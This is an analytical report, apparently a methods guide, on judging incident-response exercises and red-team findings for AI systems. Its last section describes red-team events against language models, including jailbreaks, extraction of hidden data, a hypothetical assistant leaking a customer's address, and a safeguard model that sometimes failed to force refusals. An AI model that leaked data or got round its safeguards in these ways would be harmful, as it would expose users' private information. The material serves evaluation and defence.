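| Team by scenario | One team is best at leaks and another at restoring models |
| Team by evaluator | One evaluator is unusually generous to one team |
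| Scenario by evaluator | One evaluator is strict only in the leak scenario |
| Residual | Combinations of all three, and chance |

A hard scenario or a strict evaluator doesn't disturb a ranking if every team faces both. What disturbs it is any source that moves some teams up and others down. The formula for relative reliability, which concerns how well scores separate teams, therefore leaves out the scenario and evaluator effects that all teams share:

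Reliability = *V*ₜ ÷ (*V*ₜ + *V*ₜₛ/*n*ₛ + *V*ₜₑ/*n*ₑ + *V*ᵣ/(*n*ₛ × *n*ₑ))

*V*ₜ is the variance between teams, *V*ₜₛ the team-by-scenario variance, *V*ₜₑ the team-by-evaluator variance and *V*ᵣ the residual variance. *n*ₛ is the number of scenarios and *n*ₑ the number of evaluators. Averaging over more scenarios shrinks the team-by-scenario term, but adding evaluators does not change it.

In an invented example, the variance is 0.10 for team, 0.30 for team by scenario and 0.06 for the residual. No evaluator favours any team, so *V*ₜₑ is zero.

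| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, one evaluator | 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.06) | 0.22 |
| One scenario, four evaluators | 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30 + 0.015) | 0.24 |
| Four scenarios, one evaluator each | 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.075 + 0.015) | 0.53 |
| Nine scenarios, one evaluator each | 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.033 + 0.007) | 0.71 |

Using one evaluator in each of four scenarios more than doubles the reliability of using four evaluators in one scenario, although both produce the same number of mark sheets. The reliability of a single scenario cannot exceed 0.25, however many evaluators mark it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which applies the method to ratings of AI models, treats 0.80 as adequate for decisions about individuals and 0.70 for decisions about groups. On these invented figures, the retailer would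 need nine scenarios to reach 0.70.

Reliability can be low even when the grading is good, if the participants all score about the same. In the same paper, one measure had a reliability of only 0.60, although the raters mostly agreed, because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. If all of the retailer's teams were excellent, their scores would be useless for ranking them, but the retailer would also have little reason to rank them.

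Scores are less reliable for a pass mark than for a ranking, because a team can fail just by drawing a hard scenario or a strict evaluator. The formula for a pass mark therefore adds the effects that don't involve the team to the error, divided in the same way as the others. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sets out this formula for patients and AI raters. In the invented case, if scenario difficulty had a variance of 0.20 and evaluators were equally strict, the reliability for four scenarios would drop from 0.53 to 0.42. Differences in difficulty can also distort comparisons between years when a team takes a different scenario each year.

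Organisers can estimate each of these variances separately only if every team plays every scenario and the same evaluators mark everything. They can't estimate any of them from one exercise with one team. The full design is hard for a company with two response teams, so most companies will have to rely on rough estimates of the variances' relative sizes from elsewhere.

### What happened when doctors took two scenarios

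*Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021) has some of the most useful figures, because its participants were experienced professionals handling emergencies with a team around them. The study graded individual anaesthesiologists, so applying its figures to AI response teams is an inference.

Eighteen anaesthesiologists each led the response to two simulated crises. All faced a toxic reaction to local anaesthetic. Ten also faced malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous reaction that can follow an anaesthetic, and the other eight faced hidden bleeding during surgery. Two raters independently watched each recording and scored behaviour (such as communication and decision-making) and technical performance on nine-point scales. The raters had trained in person for two days and then received individual coaching until their scores came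 close to an expert panel's.

The raters' scores for the same performance correlated at 0.69 for behaviour and 0.57 for technical skill. Doctors' scores in one crisis correlated with their scores in another at only 0.21 and 0.22, so a doctor's performance in one crisis was a poor predictor of their performance in the other.

| Source of variation in behaviour scores | Toxicity and hyperthermia (10 doctors) | Toxicity and bleeding (8 doctors) |
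|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Scenario | 0% | 44.8% |
| Rater | 0% | 6.5% |
| Doctor by scenario | 46.2% | 15.5% |
| Doctor by rater | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Scenario by rater | 3.4% | 0% |
| Residual | 17.6% | 12.6% |

For the hyperthermia group, these components imply that ten raters watching two scenarios would give a reliability of 0.49, while two raters watching ten scenarios would give 0.70. Sinz and colleagues concluded that two raters would need more than 20 scenarios to reach 0.70, but the number needed differs greatly between the groups. Ten scenarios would be enough for the hyperthermia group. No number would be enough for the bleeding group if the same two raters watched every scenario, because their disagreement about particular doctors would remain and the reliability would level off near 0.60. Using a new pair of raters for each scenario would average out that disagreement,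 and about eight scenarios would then be enough. All of these numbers are uncertain because the groups were so small, but rotating evaluators between scenarios takes an organiser very little effort.

The bleeding group also averaged 3.2 for behaviour in the toxicity scenario and 5.9 in the bleeding one. Sinz and colleagues suggest that the toxicity scenario may have been harder than intended because manikins imitate seizures badly, which would be a scenario fault. That can't fully explain the low score, since the hyperthermia group averaged about 6 in the same scenario. Perhaps some sites staged it worse than others, the eight doctors were weaker at it, or their raters were stricter.

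Performance doesn't always depend this much on the scenario. *When less is more*, a validation of a short scale for rating teamwork skills, attributes over 70 per cent of the variation to differences between students and about 19 per cent to the combination of student and exam station. Its two stations were about equally hard. Containing a data leak and investigating a biased model probably have less in common than two teamwork stations do, so the anaesthesiologists' results seem the safer guide for AI exercises. However, nobody appears to have measured how much performance in AI exercises depends on the scenario.

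### Checking single decisions

When a dozen or more teams have faced the same decision points, the pattern of passes and failures can expose a faulty decision point. Medical schools routinely analyze results this way for the objective structured clinical examination, in which students move between stations and treat an actor or a simulator at each. Mühling, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) use three measures in *Comparing Virtual Reality–Based and Traditional Physical Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE) Stations*.

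- Difficulty is the average score as a share of the maximum, so a high value means an easy station. They consider 0.4 to 0.8 ideal.
- Discrimination is the correlation between scores at one station and total scores at all the others. Above 0.3 is good and below 0.2 is insufficient.
- The discrimination index is the average score of the strongest third of candidates minus that of the weakest third. Above 0.4 is excellent and below 0.2 is insufficient.

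Suppose 12 teams take the retailer's exercise. For each decision, the organisers rank the teams by their scores on all the other decisions, so that a faulty decision can't affect the ranking used to check it. The results below are invented.

| Decision | Top four teams | Middle four | Bottom four | Difficulty | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate the email alert | 4 correct | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
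| Phone the supplier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Take the assistant offline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Cut off access to order records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Strong teams do better than weak ones on the email alert, as they should on a good test. Strong teams fail to phone the supplier as often as weak ones do, so that decision may depend on luck, such as which participant opened the contact list. Taking the assistant offline is the most suspicious decision, because strong teams do worse on it than weak ones. A wrong answer key would produce this result if the better teams had found the narrower fix and lost a mark for it. But the decision might also test a separate skill that the strong teams lack, so the organisers still have to read the logs.

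Twelve teams is a small sample for this purpose. If team strength made no difference, even the email alert's gap of four passes to one would appear, in one direction or the other, about one time in seven. The statistics are best used to choose which decisions to investigate, not to delete any automatically.

The way staff deliver a case might also affect these measures. Mühling and colleagues randomly assigned medical students to the same emergency either in virtual reality (57 students) or at a physical station (66), and used identical mark sheets for both. The case was septic shock on one day and anaphylactic shock on the other. Difficulty was similar in both formats, but discrimination for septic shock was 0.40 in virtual reality and 0.12 at the physical station, and for anaphylactic shock it was 0.33 and 0.25. With roughly 30 students for each case in each format, even the larger gap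 could be due to chance. If the gap is real, a weak result for the retailer's email alert might reflect how the alert looked on screen more than the decision to escalate it.

Pell et al. (2010) complained in *How to measure the quality of the OSCE* that few papers used more than one or two measures of quality. Papers could also use *R*², which shows how closely checklist scores follow the examiners' overall grades. In *Evaluating the validity evidence of an OSCE*, *R*² was between 0.57 and 0.67 at four stations and 0.16 at the fifth, where ten students failed. Such a low value at one station suggests that its checklist gives marks for something other than what examiners recognise as competence. The same comparison is possible in an exercise if the evaluator gives an overall rating.

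### When every team fails

None of these measures can explain the last row of the invented table, in which all 12 teams failed to cut off access. If competent teams each independently had a 20 per cent chance of lapsing, the chance of all 12 lapsing would be about four in a billion, so something common to all the teams must have caused the failures. It could have been a missing attachment or a training course that never covered access rights, but we can't tell which by counting failures.

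| Evidence | Suggests a bad inject | Suggests a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message logs | The cue was missing, late or incomplete on every screen | Teams opened the complete cue in time |
| Participants' messages and accounts | Many asked for the same missing fact, or misread a phrase in the same way | They understood the leak but didn't know they could cut off access |
| Outsiders who took the same version | They also failed | They succeeded |
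| Similar decisions elsewhere in the exercise | The same teams succeeded when the cue was clear | The same teams failed again |
| Plan and training | Teams had learned the right step from different sources | The common plan or course omits the step |

The outsiders' result counts only if they received the same files as the teams, and in the retailer's trial run they didn't. Outsiders may also be more skilled than the teams, which would make a poor inject look fair. The scenario and the team can also both be at fault, if the cue was vague and the training was poor.

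Vykopal and colleagues, who run cybersecurity exercises on the web platform INJECT, ask similar questions after the first run of a new scenario. They consider whether the exercise suits the participants' level if most teams miss the objectives. If teams depart from the expected path, the researchers use a graph of which actions triggered which events to decide whether the teams found a valid alternative or the scenario has a weakness.

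### The INJECT studies

Two studies from 2026 apply some of these ideas to incident-response exercises on the INJECT platform. They apparently share a group of participants from late 2024, so they don't independently confirm each other. The group had 81 people, mostly students, in 24 teams. One team declined to let the researchers use its data, which left 76 people in 23 teams.

*Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) analysed two 90-minute exercises. In one, 13 Czech university teams investigated malware that was stealing data. In the other, at an event in Estonia, 11 other teams (five from universities, five from vocational schools and one of educators) handled a phishing incident, and the dataset covers ten of them. The platform recorded 17 or 18 milestones in each exercise, such as blocking a malicious website. A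 script gave each team two points for each important milestone it reached, one for each secondary milestone and none for those it missed.

Two instructors also graded each team's emails from 0 to 2 on organisation, suitability for the reader and correct English. They differed on 10 per cent of the grades, never by more than one point, and settled the differences in one round of discussion. That is good agreement, but the paper reports no kappa, and chance would explain much of the agreement if most emails earned the top grade. The researchers also tried language models as graders. The better one, GPT-5.2, had a typical error of 0.71 points, compared with a typical difference of 0.32 between the instructors.

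Švábenský and colleagues compared teams by using software to cluster those that reached similar milestones at similar times and in a similar order. They then measured how much milestone scores differed within each cluster, using the root mean square difference, which gives large gaps extra weight. In the malware exercise, the difference was 0.45, compared with an average of 0.53 for all possible groupings. In the phishing exercise, it was 0.79, compared with 1.12. The clusters provided a basis for practical feedback. For example, one group of malware teams used the technical tools but forgot to contact people such as the data protection officer.

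This test of clustering is partly circular because both the clusters and the scores come from the milestone logs. If a milestone failed to register a correct action, the error would affect both, and the clusters and scores would still agree.

Only two teams succeeded in the phishing exercise. The scenario may have been too hard, or the participants, many of whom were still at vocational school, may have had too little experience. Comparing the two exercises can't show which explanation is right, because different teams took part in each.

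Borchers and colleagues used data from five exercises, four of which the Czech teams took in sequence, to study what predicts whether a team completes a milestone. Three people classified the teams' emails by the level of thinking they demanded, from simple acknowledgement to creating something new. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.555 to 0.678. The researchers then used a score of 0, 1 or 2 for the gap between the level of thinking each milestone required and the highest level in the related emails.

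Each extra step in that gap was associated with 35 per cent lower odds of completing the milestone (95 per cent confidence interval, 10 to 52 per cent). But the model's fixed effects explained only 4 per cent of the variation. The researchers also coded a missing email as the largest gap, even though some milestones, such as blocking an address, needed no email.

A different model, trained on the text of the emails and the activity logs, predicted success better. Given one completed and one missed milestone, it would rate the completed one as more likely to succeed about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its predictions could help an instructor notice a struggling team, but they don't explain why the team is struggling. A team may go quiet because it is lost or because an inject never arrived.

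Differences between teams accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in milestone success. The model had no term for how hard each milestone was, so the other 80 per cent mixes difficulty with everything else, and we can't tell how much a score reflected the team and how much the scenario. The four Czech exercises might allow that calculation, since the same teams took part in all of them.

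### From students to professional AI teams

Švábenský and colleagues caution that their findings may be reliable only for similar students. Professionals would probably produce different numbers, for several reasons. The Czech instructor balanced the teams by skill, which probably made them more alike than a company's day and night shifts. All teams wrote in a second language, used simplified tools and contacted the other characters only by email. A professional team has its own response plan, habits and managers, and in an AI incident it may depend on an outside supplier for facts about the model. Vykopal and colleagues list no exercises about a failing AI system.

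The methods carry over to AI exercises better than the results do. A company can log milestones, have two people grade the same emails and look for decisions that strong teams miss, whoever its participants are. The anaesthesiologists' results make it likely that even experienced teams' scores would still depend on the choice of scenario.

The main obstacle will be the small number of teams. A retailer with two response teams can calculate kappa over their decisions, but it can't estimate variance components or compare the top third of teams with the bottom third. Several companies could pool their results if they ran the same scenario with the same evaluation form. Public-health agencies could have pooled theirs for years, but Savoia and colleagues found that the agencies seldom used common measures and were reluctant to publish their data for fear of criticism. AI companies may be at least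 as reluctant, because their poor results would interest customers and regulators.

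## Confirming what an incident-response exercise found

A company with two response teams can't rank them reliably from one exercise, but it can still act on individual observations if it confirms them. An observation such as "the analyst closed the alert" becomes a finding when reviewers have established the facts, named a cause, stated how sure they are and assigned someone to correct it. A retest shows whether the correction worked. Many of the rules below come from US nuclear emergency exercises, so applying them to AI incidents is an inference.

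### Comparing the evidence

The reviewers have three sources for how the retailer's analyst came to close the alert about 40 emails.

| Source | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System log | She opened the alert at 10:51 and closed it 40 seconds later | Whether she read it properly, and why she closed it |
| Evaluator's notes | She spoke to nobody before closing it | What she was thinking |
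| Her own account | She took the emails for a marketing campaign | Whether she thought so then or worked it out afterwards |

Agreement between sources is weak evidence if one source depends on another. An evaluator who copied an event's time from the log has not confirmed it, and participants who talked about the exercise may all repeat one person's memory. Participants should therefore write down what they remember before any group discussion.

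No single source is best for every fact. A log is usually better than memory for establishing when something happened, provided the clocks agree, but it won't include an order given aloud. In the nuclear licensing appeal, a supervisor's signed statement settled a point that was missing from the examiners' notes.

Reviewers should state their confidence in the facts separately from their confidence in the cause. They can be almost certain that the analyst closed the alert but should be less sure why, because the only evidence is her own explanation. If she had typed "promo?" in her notes at 10:51, that explanation would be much better supported. How sure reviewers need to be depends on the correction. Moderate evidence is enough to justify an hour's practice with email alerts, but not to justify replacing the alert system.

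### Letting participants contest the facts

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades how state and local authorities respond in exercises around nuclear power stations. Under FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2015), officials brief the participants on preliminary results and listen to their views, and may raise possible problems before deciding how serious each one is. The state receives a draft report within 30 days of the exercise and has until day 60 to comment in writing on its accuracy and on the classification of problems. FEMA completes the report by day 90. For the most serious problems, a faster process lets the state appeal the classification within 20 days of the exercise.

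A newer edition has replaced this manual. According to FEMA's *2023 RPM Change Summary* (2023), the new edition reorganised the rules on correcting and reporting the most serious findings, so some of these deadlines may have changed.

The retailer could do all this in two weeks. Showing participants the timeline and evidence before the proposed marks would help, because people who have seen a bad mark tend to argue about it. Participants should be able to contest the cause as well as the facts.

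Evaluators can misunderstand what they see, particularly if they watch only one room. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the procedure that nuclear inspectors have followed since July, tells them to verify the facts of any weakness the station did not report, including actions at a facility the inspector wasn't watching. At the retailer, an analyst might appear to ignore an alert because a colleague in another office had already escalated it.

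### Separate lists for separate causes

CISA's Cyber Storm is a national exercise held every two years. In April 2024, more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations spent three days responding to simulated attacks on badly configured cloud services. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) draws on observers' records, questionnaires, debriefs, two kinds of follow-up meeting, and what planners discovered while designing the exercise. It presents eight findings, each with recommendations from participants.

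CISA says the first finding relates to the technical scenario and the other seven apply broadly to incident response. The first finding, about cloud security, is that participants varied widely in how well they understood which security tasks belong to the customer and which to the cloud provider, and that many customers were surprised by how little of their data the provider could see. The others cover matters such as reporting incidents to the government and sharing information between countries.

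This "scenario" finding therefore concerns the scenario's subject rather than a fault in the scenario, and none of the eight headings covers flaws in the exercise. That omission is understandable when the aim is to improve cooperation and nobody needs a grade. But if the customers were surprised because an inject had misdescribed the provider's role, their surprise would be evidence about the inject, and a reader would need to know that before buying training in cloud security.

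Other reports divide their results differently. The standard American form, reproduced in the *HSEEP After-Action Report Template* from Missouri's emergency management agency, arranges results by objective and capability and rates how well participants performed each one. An NRC inspection report on an exercise at the Omaha Public Power District lists "problems identified with the scenario" as a weakness alongside a slow response to a fire and poor information from the control room, so a hurried reader could take all three for failures by the staff.

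FEMA's *New Terms to Classify REPP Exercise-Related Observations and Issues* (2015) separates poor performance from inadequate plans. A Level 1 Finding is poor performance that could cast doubt on whether the authorities can protect the public. A Level 2 Finding is poor performance that would not endanger the public by itself, and a Plan Issue is an inadequacy in the plan or procedures. However, the manual published earlier that year tells officials to record poor performance as a performance problem even if it resulted from following a bad plan. This makes sense for a regulator who needs to know whether the public would be safe, but a company using the same rule to decide whom to train would send people to training for following their instructions.

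An AI exercise report could have three lists, one for participants, one for plans and tools, and one for the exercise itself. The retailer's report might include these entries.

| List | Finding | Cause and confidence | Correction and owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | An analyst closed the alert about 40 emails | She mistook a leak for a campaign (moderate) | Practice in checking bulk emails; head of security | A different alert in a different scenario |
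| Plans and tools | The team could not see which model version was running | No access to the version screen (moderate, until someone checks on a normal day) | Grant read access; platform engineer | Ask the night shift to open the screen |
| Exercise | The 09:40 email lacked its log extract | A writer's late edit (almost certain) | Check attachments after every edit; exercise director | A trial run with the final files |
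| Exercise | A controller prompted the team about the regulator | An unscripted question (almost certain) | Rebrief controllers; exercise director | Review the recordings of the next exercise |

The version screen belongs on the exercise list instead if the team lost access only because the exercise used guest accounts.

Each correction also needs a deadline. FEMA's 2015 manual allowed 120 days for the most serious problems, about a year for faults in a plan, and until the next exercise, two years later, for lesser problems. The Tennessee Emergency Management Agency's *Corrective Action Program* recommends a system for validating earlier corrections. The retailer should therefore keep the analyst's entry open until she or her colleagues pass a retest, even after the training course.

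### Why repeating the scenario may only test memory

If the retailer runs the same exercise again in six months, the analyst will escalate the alert about 40 emails. She will get the same mark whether she has learned to investigate bulk emails or just remembers that these emails were a leak.

*Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes a test on a working reactor that went wrong despite careful rehearsal. Dave Lochbaum, a critic of the nuclear industry, wrote it for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Two days before the test, at the Millstone station in Connecticut, the operators practised it several times in a simulator. Each operator had a "peer checker" who followed the written procedure and watched for mistakes. During the test, an operator turned a switch the wrong way, and neither the checker nor a supervisor noticed. The operator then turned it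 the wrong way three more times, and the reactor's power rose by 8 per cent, although the test was not supposed to change it.

Lochbaum gives two reasons why the rehearsals didn't help. Some of the people who had practised were replaced by colleagues who hadn't. The operators also made no mistakes in the simulator, so the rehearsals didn't test whether the checkers would catch one. Similarly, an AI team that rehearses only successful shutdowns never learns whether anyone would notice a failed one.

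Lochbaum suspects that emergency exercises have similar weaknesses, although he does not report that stations rehearse the graded scenario. He complains that organisers schedule the exercises months ahead, in working hours, and nearly always finish them within a few hours. An exception was Southern Exposure 2015, which ran for three days in July and two in September at a station in South Carolina, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness*. He suggests that organisers remove one or two of the usual responders, delay others at the door as if they were arriving in the middle of the night, or change shifts after three or four hours.

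The NRC treats rehearsal of the graded scenario as a risk. If the same staff have recently practised a large part of it, inspectors may conclude that the exercise no longer tests key skills, and the agency can ask for another one.

A good retest checks the same skill in a different scenario. In the retailer's next scenario, the assistant might copy customer files to an unfamiliar storage account late in the afternoon. Another inject should show it sending a large batch of emails for a genuine campaign, because otherwise an analyst could pass by escalating everything. The new scenario may be harder or easier than the old one, so the retailer could have a team that has seen neither try both to get a rough idea of the difference.

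Passing one retest is still weak evidence that the problem is fixed. An analyst who recognises such leaks only half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing one retest, but a 12.5 per cent chance of passing three independent ones. The NRC warns inspectors that a single success, perhaps by one well-drilled team, does not necessarily show that a problem is solved. It also tells them that a single recurrence does not automatically prove the correction failed, and asks them to look at the whole history of drills and real events.

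Repeating the same scenario can still be useful after fixing the exercise. The retailer could put the missing log extract back into the 09:40 email and give the scenario to a team that has never seen it.

### A second attempt during the exercise

FEMA sometimes lets participants correct a mistake on the spot and perform the action again, which it calls redemonstration. FEMA's 2015 manual sets out these steps. The practice seems to be at least two decades old, since FEMA's *Interim Radiological Emergency Preparedness (REP) Program Manual* (2002) has a section headed "Correct Issues Immediately".

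1. Before the exercise, FEMA and the local authorities agree which actions are eligible.
2. An evaluator who sees a mistake tells the controller.
3. If a second attempt would not interrupt the exercise, the controller or a colleague retrains the staff involved.
4. The staff perform the action again.
5. If they succeed, the report still records the original problem and adds a note on the correction.

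Suppose one of the retailer's engineers revokes the wrong database key, gets five minutes of instruction and then revokes the right one. The second attempt shows that she had the necessary access, that the command worked that time and that she could follow the instructions. It doesn't show that she will remember the command next month, or that she would have known without being told that the key needed revoking.

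The method therefore works better for mistakes in carrying out an action than for failures to notice something. If a controller tells the analyst why the email alert mattered and then shows it to her again, she will escalate it, and the reviewers will learn only that she is able to. For the same reason, a successful second attempt shouldn't replace the first mark in the score.

### Building exercises around ways to fail

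If a retest uses a new story, organisers need to decide what it should share with the old one. In *Preparedness Exercises 2.0*, Jackson and McKay (2011) propose that exercises share the ways a response can fail. They borrow the idea from engineers, who list a machine's "failure modes" and estimate how likely and damaging each one is.

Planners first map the parts of a response, such as understanding the situation, allocating resources and sending them out. For each part they list what could go wrong under four headings: planning and organisation, equipment and technology, staff shortages and human error, and outside causes. They then estimate how often each failure would occur and how much it would reduce performance. In Jackson and McKay's example, an area can feed 1,000 evacuees for a week if everything works. Poor coordination between agencies might cut that to 900, and several failures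 together to 600.

In this way, an exercise can reveal problems that would affect other kinds of incidents too. If a chemical-attack exercise goes badly because the radios fail, the next exercise doesn't have to involve chemicals. At the retailer, an engineer who can't be reached would delay the response to a data leak, a biased model or a supplier's outage.

Jackson and McKay define reliability as the probability that a response will deliver a given level of performance in a future incident. They estimate it by simulating a large number of cases when there are many failure modes, but the retailer has only three and can calculate it by hand. Suppose its team normally stops a leak in 20 minutes, and three independent failures can cause delays (the figures are invented).

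| Failure | Probability in any one incident | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The first alert gets stuck in a filter | 10% | 15 minutes |
| Nobody can reach the on-call engineer | 20% | 30 minutes |
| The supplier gives wrong information | 25% | 15 minutes |

The team stops the leak within 30 minutes only if nothing goes wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 54 per cent. The probability of stopping it within 40 minutes is 78 per cent, and within an hour about 94 per cent. Halving the chance that the engineer is out of reach would raise the 40-minute figure to 88 per cent, so the retailer can compare how much a second on-call engineer and other improvements would help.

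The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, but failures often happen together, for example at three in the morning, when the engineer is asleep and the supplier has only a junior person on its support desk. If the supplier were wrong every time the engineer was out of reach, the chance of success within an hour would fall from 94 to 80 per cent.

The probabilities are even harder to estimate. Jackson and McKay acknowledge that one exercise is essentially one observation. If a failure has a 20 per cent chance of occurring in each exercise, the retailer would need 14 exercises to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They propose combining results from a programme of exercises and real incidents. That works if the failure is about equally likely in each, which is doubtful for an AI system whose supplier keeps changing the model.

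The type of exercise also limits what planners can learn about a failure.

| Type of exercise | What it can show | What it can't show directly |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table | Serious gaps in planning | Failures that appear only when people use real equipment |
| Demands beyond what the response was built for | Which part breaks first, including breakdowns nobody expected | How often that part would break in an ordinary incident |
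| A failure written into the script | How well the team adapts, and the damage if it can't | How likely the failure is |
| One part of the response tested alone | How that part works in detail | Failures that start elsewhere and spread to it |

The retailer should exclude faults in the exercise from its reliability estimate. The missing log extract, for example, is not evidence of how often real alerts arrive incomplete.

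### Exercises and real emergencies

A team could pass every retest and still do badly in a real leak. In 2011, Jackson and McKay wrote that there was still no effective way to assess whether a response system would perform well in a future incident. They thought that completing an exercise showed something about preparedness, but that it was often unclear what or how much. The Millstone case is a warning, but it covers only one rehearsal and one reactor test, so it can't show how often good rehearsals precede bad performances.

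To test directly whether exercise scores predict real performance, researchers would grade teams in exercises and then grade the same kinds of decision in real incidents. Even if the two had a correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 teams for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Also, if companies retrain every team that does badly in an exercise, those teams may do well in the next real incident, and the exercise will look like a poor predictor because the retraining worked.

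A company can still learn from its own incidents. FEMA considers giving authorities exercise credit for responding to a real emergency if, among other things, they mobilised key staff promptly and set up communications with other organisations. They must document this with a timeline, communications logs and a list of decisions. The retailer could keep the same records after a real leak and grade the response with the answer key it uses in exercises. If the team takes 11 minutes to cut off access in exercises and an hour in a real incident, it should find out what the exercises left out. For example, the engineer may have been on holiday, which rarely happens during an exercise because everyone knows the date months ahead.

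### Who should grade

The organisation under test knows its systems best and has the most to lose from a bad result. In 2013 the NRC found violations after a mock attack at a nuclear site run by FirstEnergy. The company blamed the way its own staff had managed the drill and said its protective strategy was sound, according to the Observer-Reporter's *NRC issues with attack drill at nuclear site*. Lochbaum told the same newspaper that the drill had exposed real security problems. FirstEnergy's explanation was plausible, since poor control has spoiled many such exercises, but it also suited the company. Outsiders would have found it easier to believe if the people running the drill had not worked for FirstEnergy.

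The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both inside and outside graders for emergency exercises. The nuclear station reviews its own performance first. Inspectors don't share their observations, even when they agree with the station, until senior managers have seen the station's draft conclusions and the station has recorded the managers' comments. The inspectors then compare their findings with the station's. This process grades the response and also tests whether the station can find its own weaknesses, as it must in drills without inspectors.

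Two independent lists can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses both sides missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the retailer's own reviewers find eight real weaknesses, outsiders find six, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12, and the two groups have found ten between them, so about two probably remain. The estimate is not valid if the groups shared their findings beforehand, and even if they didn't, the true number is likely to be higher because both groups tend to notice the same obvious problems.

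Outside evaluators also have weaknesses. They may not know that the retailer's plan allows staff to disable a single tool, and a consultant who hopes to be hired again may go easy on the client. Their time also costs money, and the NRC budgets 80 to 85 hours for one inspection of this kind. A company that can't afford that much could hire them only for the findings in which its own staff have the most at stake, such as a failure that managers want to blame on the exercise.

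## Confirming what a red-team exercise found

A red team that attacks an AI model usually hands over transcripts in which the model did something it shouldn't have. A transcript is good evidence that the model produced certain words once, but the organisation still has to find out whether the version its customers use would do the same, how often, and how much harm would follow.

Suppose the retailer hires five testers to attack its customer-service assistant for two weeks. They file 14 reports, and in one, the assistant gave a tester a stranger's delivery address. (All figures about this red team are invented.) The retailer can confirm that finding in seven steps, starting before the testers begin work.

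1. Write down what counts as a success.
2. Check that the tested system matches the one customers use.
3. Repeat the attempt.
4. Have someone independent judge the outputs.
5. Merge duplicate reports.
6. Rate the harm.
7. Retest after the fix.

Most of the evidence below comes from red-teaming AI models, so these steps rely less on evidence from other fields than the rules for incident-response exercises do.

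### What counts as a success

AI Village, a group of machine-learning and security specialists, has run large public red-team events at DEF CON, a hacking conference. In 2023 more than 2,200 people attempted the 21 challenges listed in the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit-card number, which anyone who knows the number can grade. Another was to make a model contradict itself in a way an independent third party would find clear, and two graders could easily disagree about whether a participant had succeeded.

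The retailer could define success as a reply containing a name, address or order detail of any customer other than the one logged in. The definition also has to exclude made-up details, because a language model can invent a convincing address without exposing anyone's data. If the retailer fills its test database with fictional customers whose details appear nowhere else, an address in a reply that matches one in the database almost certainly came from there.

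Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success criterion from the judge. The criterion is what the organisation cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks company policy. The judge is the person or software that decides in practice whether an answer meets it, often imperfectly. A criterion can be precise and still useless, as in their example of a rule that counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

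The requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that used 160 supposedly harmful requests, each meant to break AI companies' usage policies. Models complied with between 31 and 52 per cent of them without any attack. But some of the requests were for things that no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid, such as tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, the researchers found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly acceptable. The percentages may therefore overstate how unsafe the models were.

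AI Village's 2023 event sought single examples of bad behaviour, but AI Village announced that its 2024 event would ask for real evaluations. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) describe how they judged the 2024 event. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports on OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges asked whether each flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's published documentation.

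The documentation therefore served as the answer key, but it had gaps. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The document he had been given could be read as supporting that use, but another document, which the organisers hadn't given to participants, ruled it out. The judges added the exclusion to the main document.

The judges also changed their criteria during the event. On the first day most reports contained a single bad answer, so the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples and kept $500 for evidence of a general failure. By the end of the day they had so many examples of jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a model's safeguards) that they stopped paying $50 for them. Both the original standard and the later change frustrated one security engineer, but he went on to earn $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the small prizes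 kept him going. Keeping participants involved is a good reason to change the rules of a public event, but a count of accepted reports from that weekend mixes different standards. The retailer should log any such change and rejudge earlier reports under the new rule before counting them.

### Checking which system the testers attacked

While reading the reports, the OLMo judges discovered that the safeguards didn't guarantee a refusal, as they had expected them to. A separate model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and answers. When it found one, the system asked OLMo to try again with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. The participants' successes were real for the system they attacked, but some might have failed against the stricter version the judges had expected. In an incident-response exercise, this difference between the expected and actual safeguards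 would be a scenario fault.

Organisers can also remove safeguards on purpose for a test. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the organisers of the 2023 event needed access keys that AI companies wouldn't cancel when participants kept asking for forbidden content. An ordinary attacker might have lost the account after a few tries. Removing that obstacle lets testers learn more about the model, but the result overstates how easily an outsider could attack the whole service.

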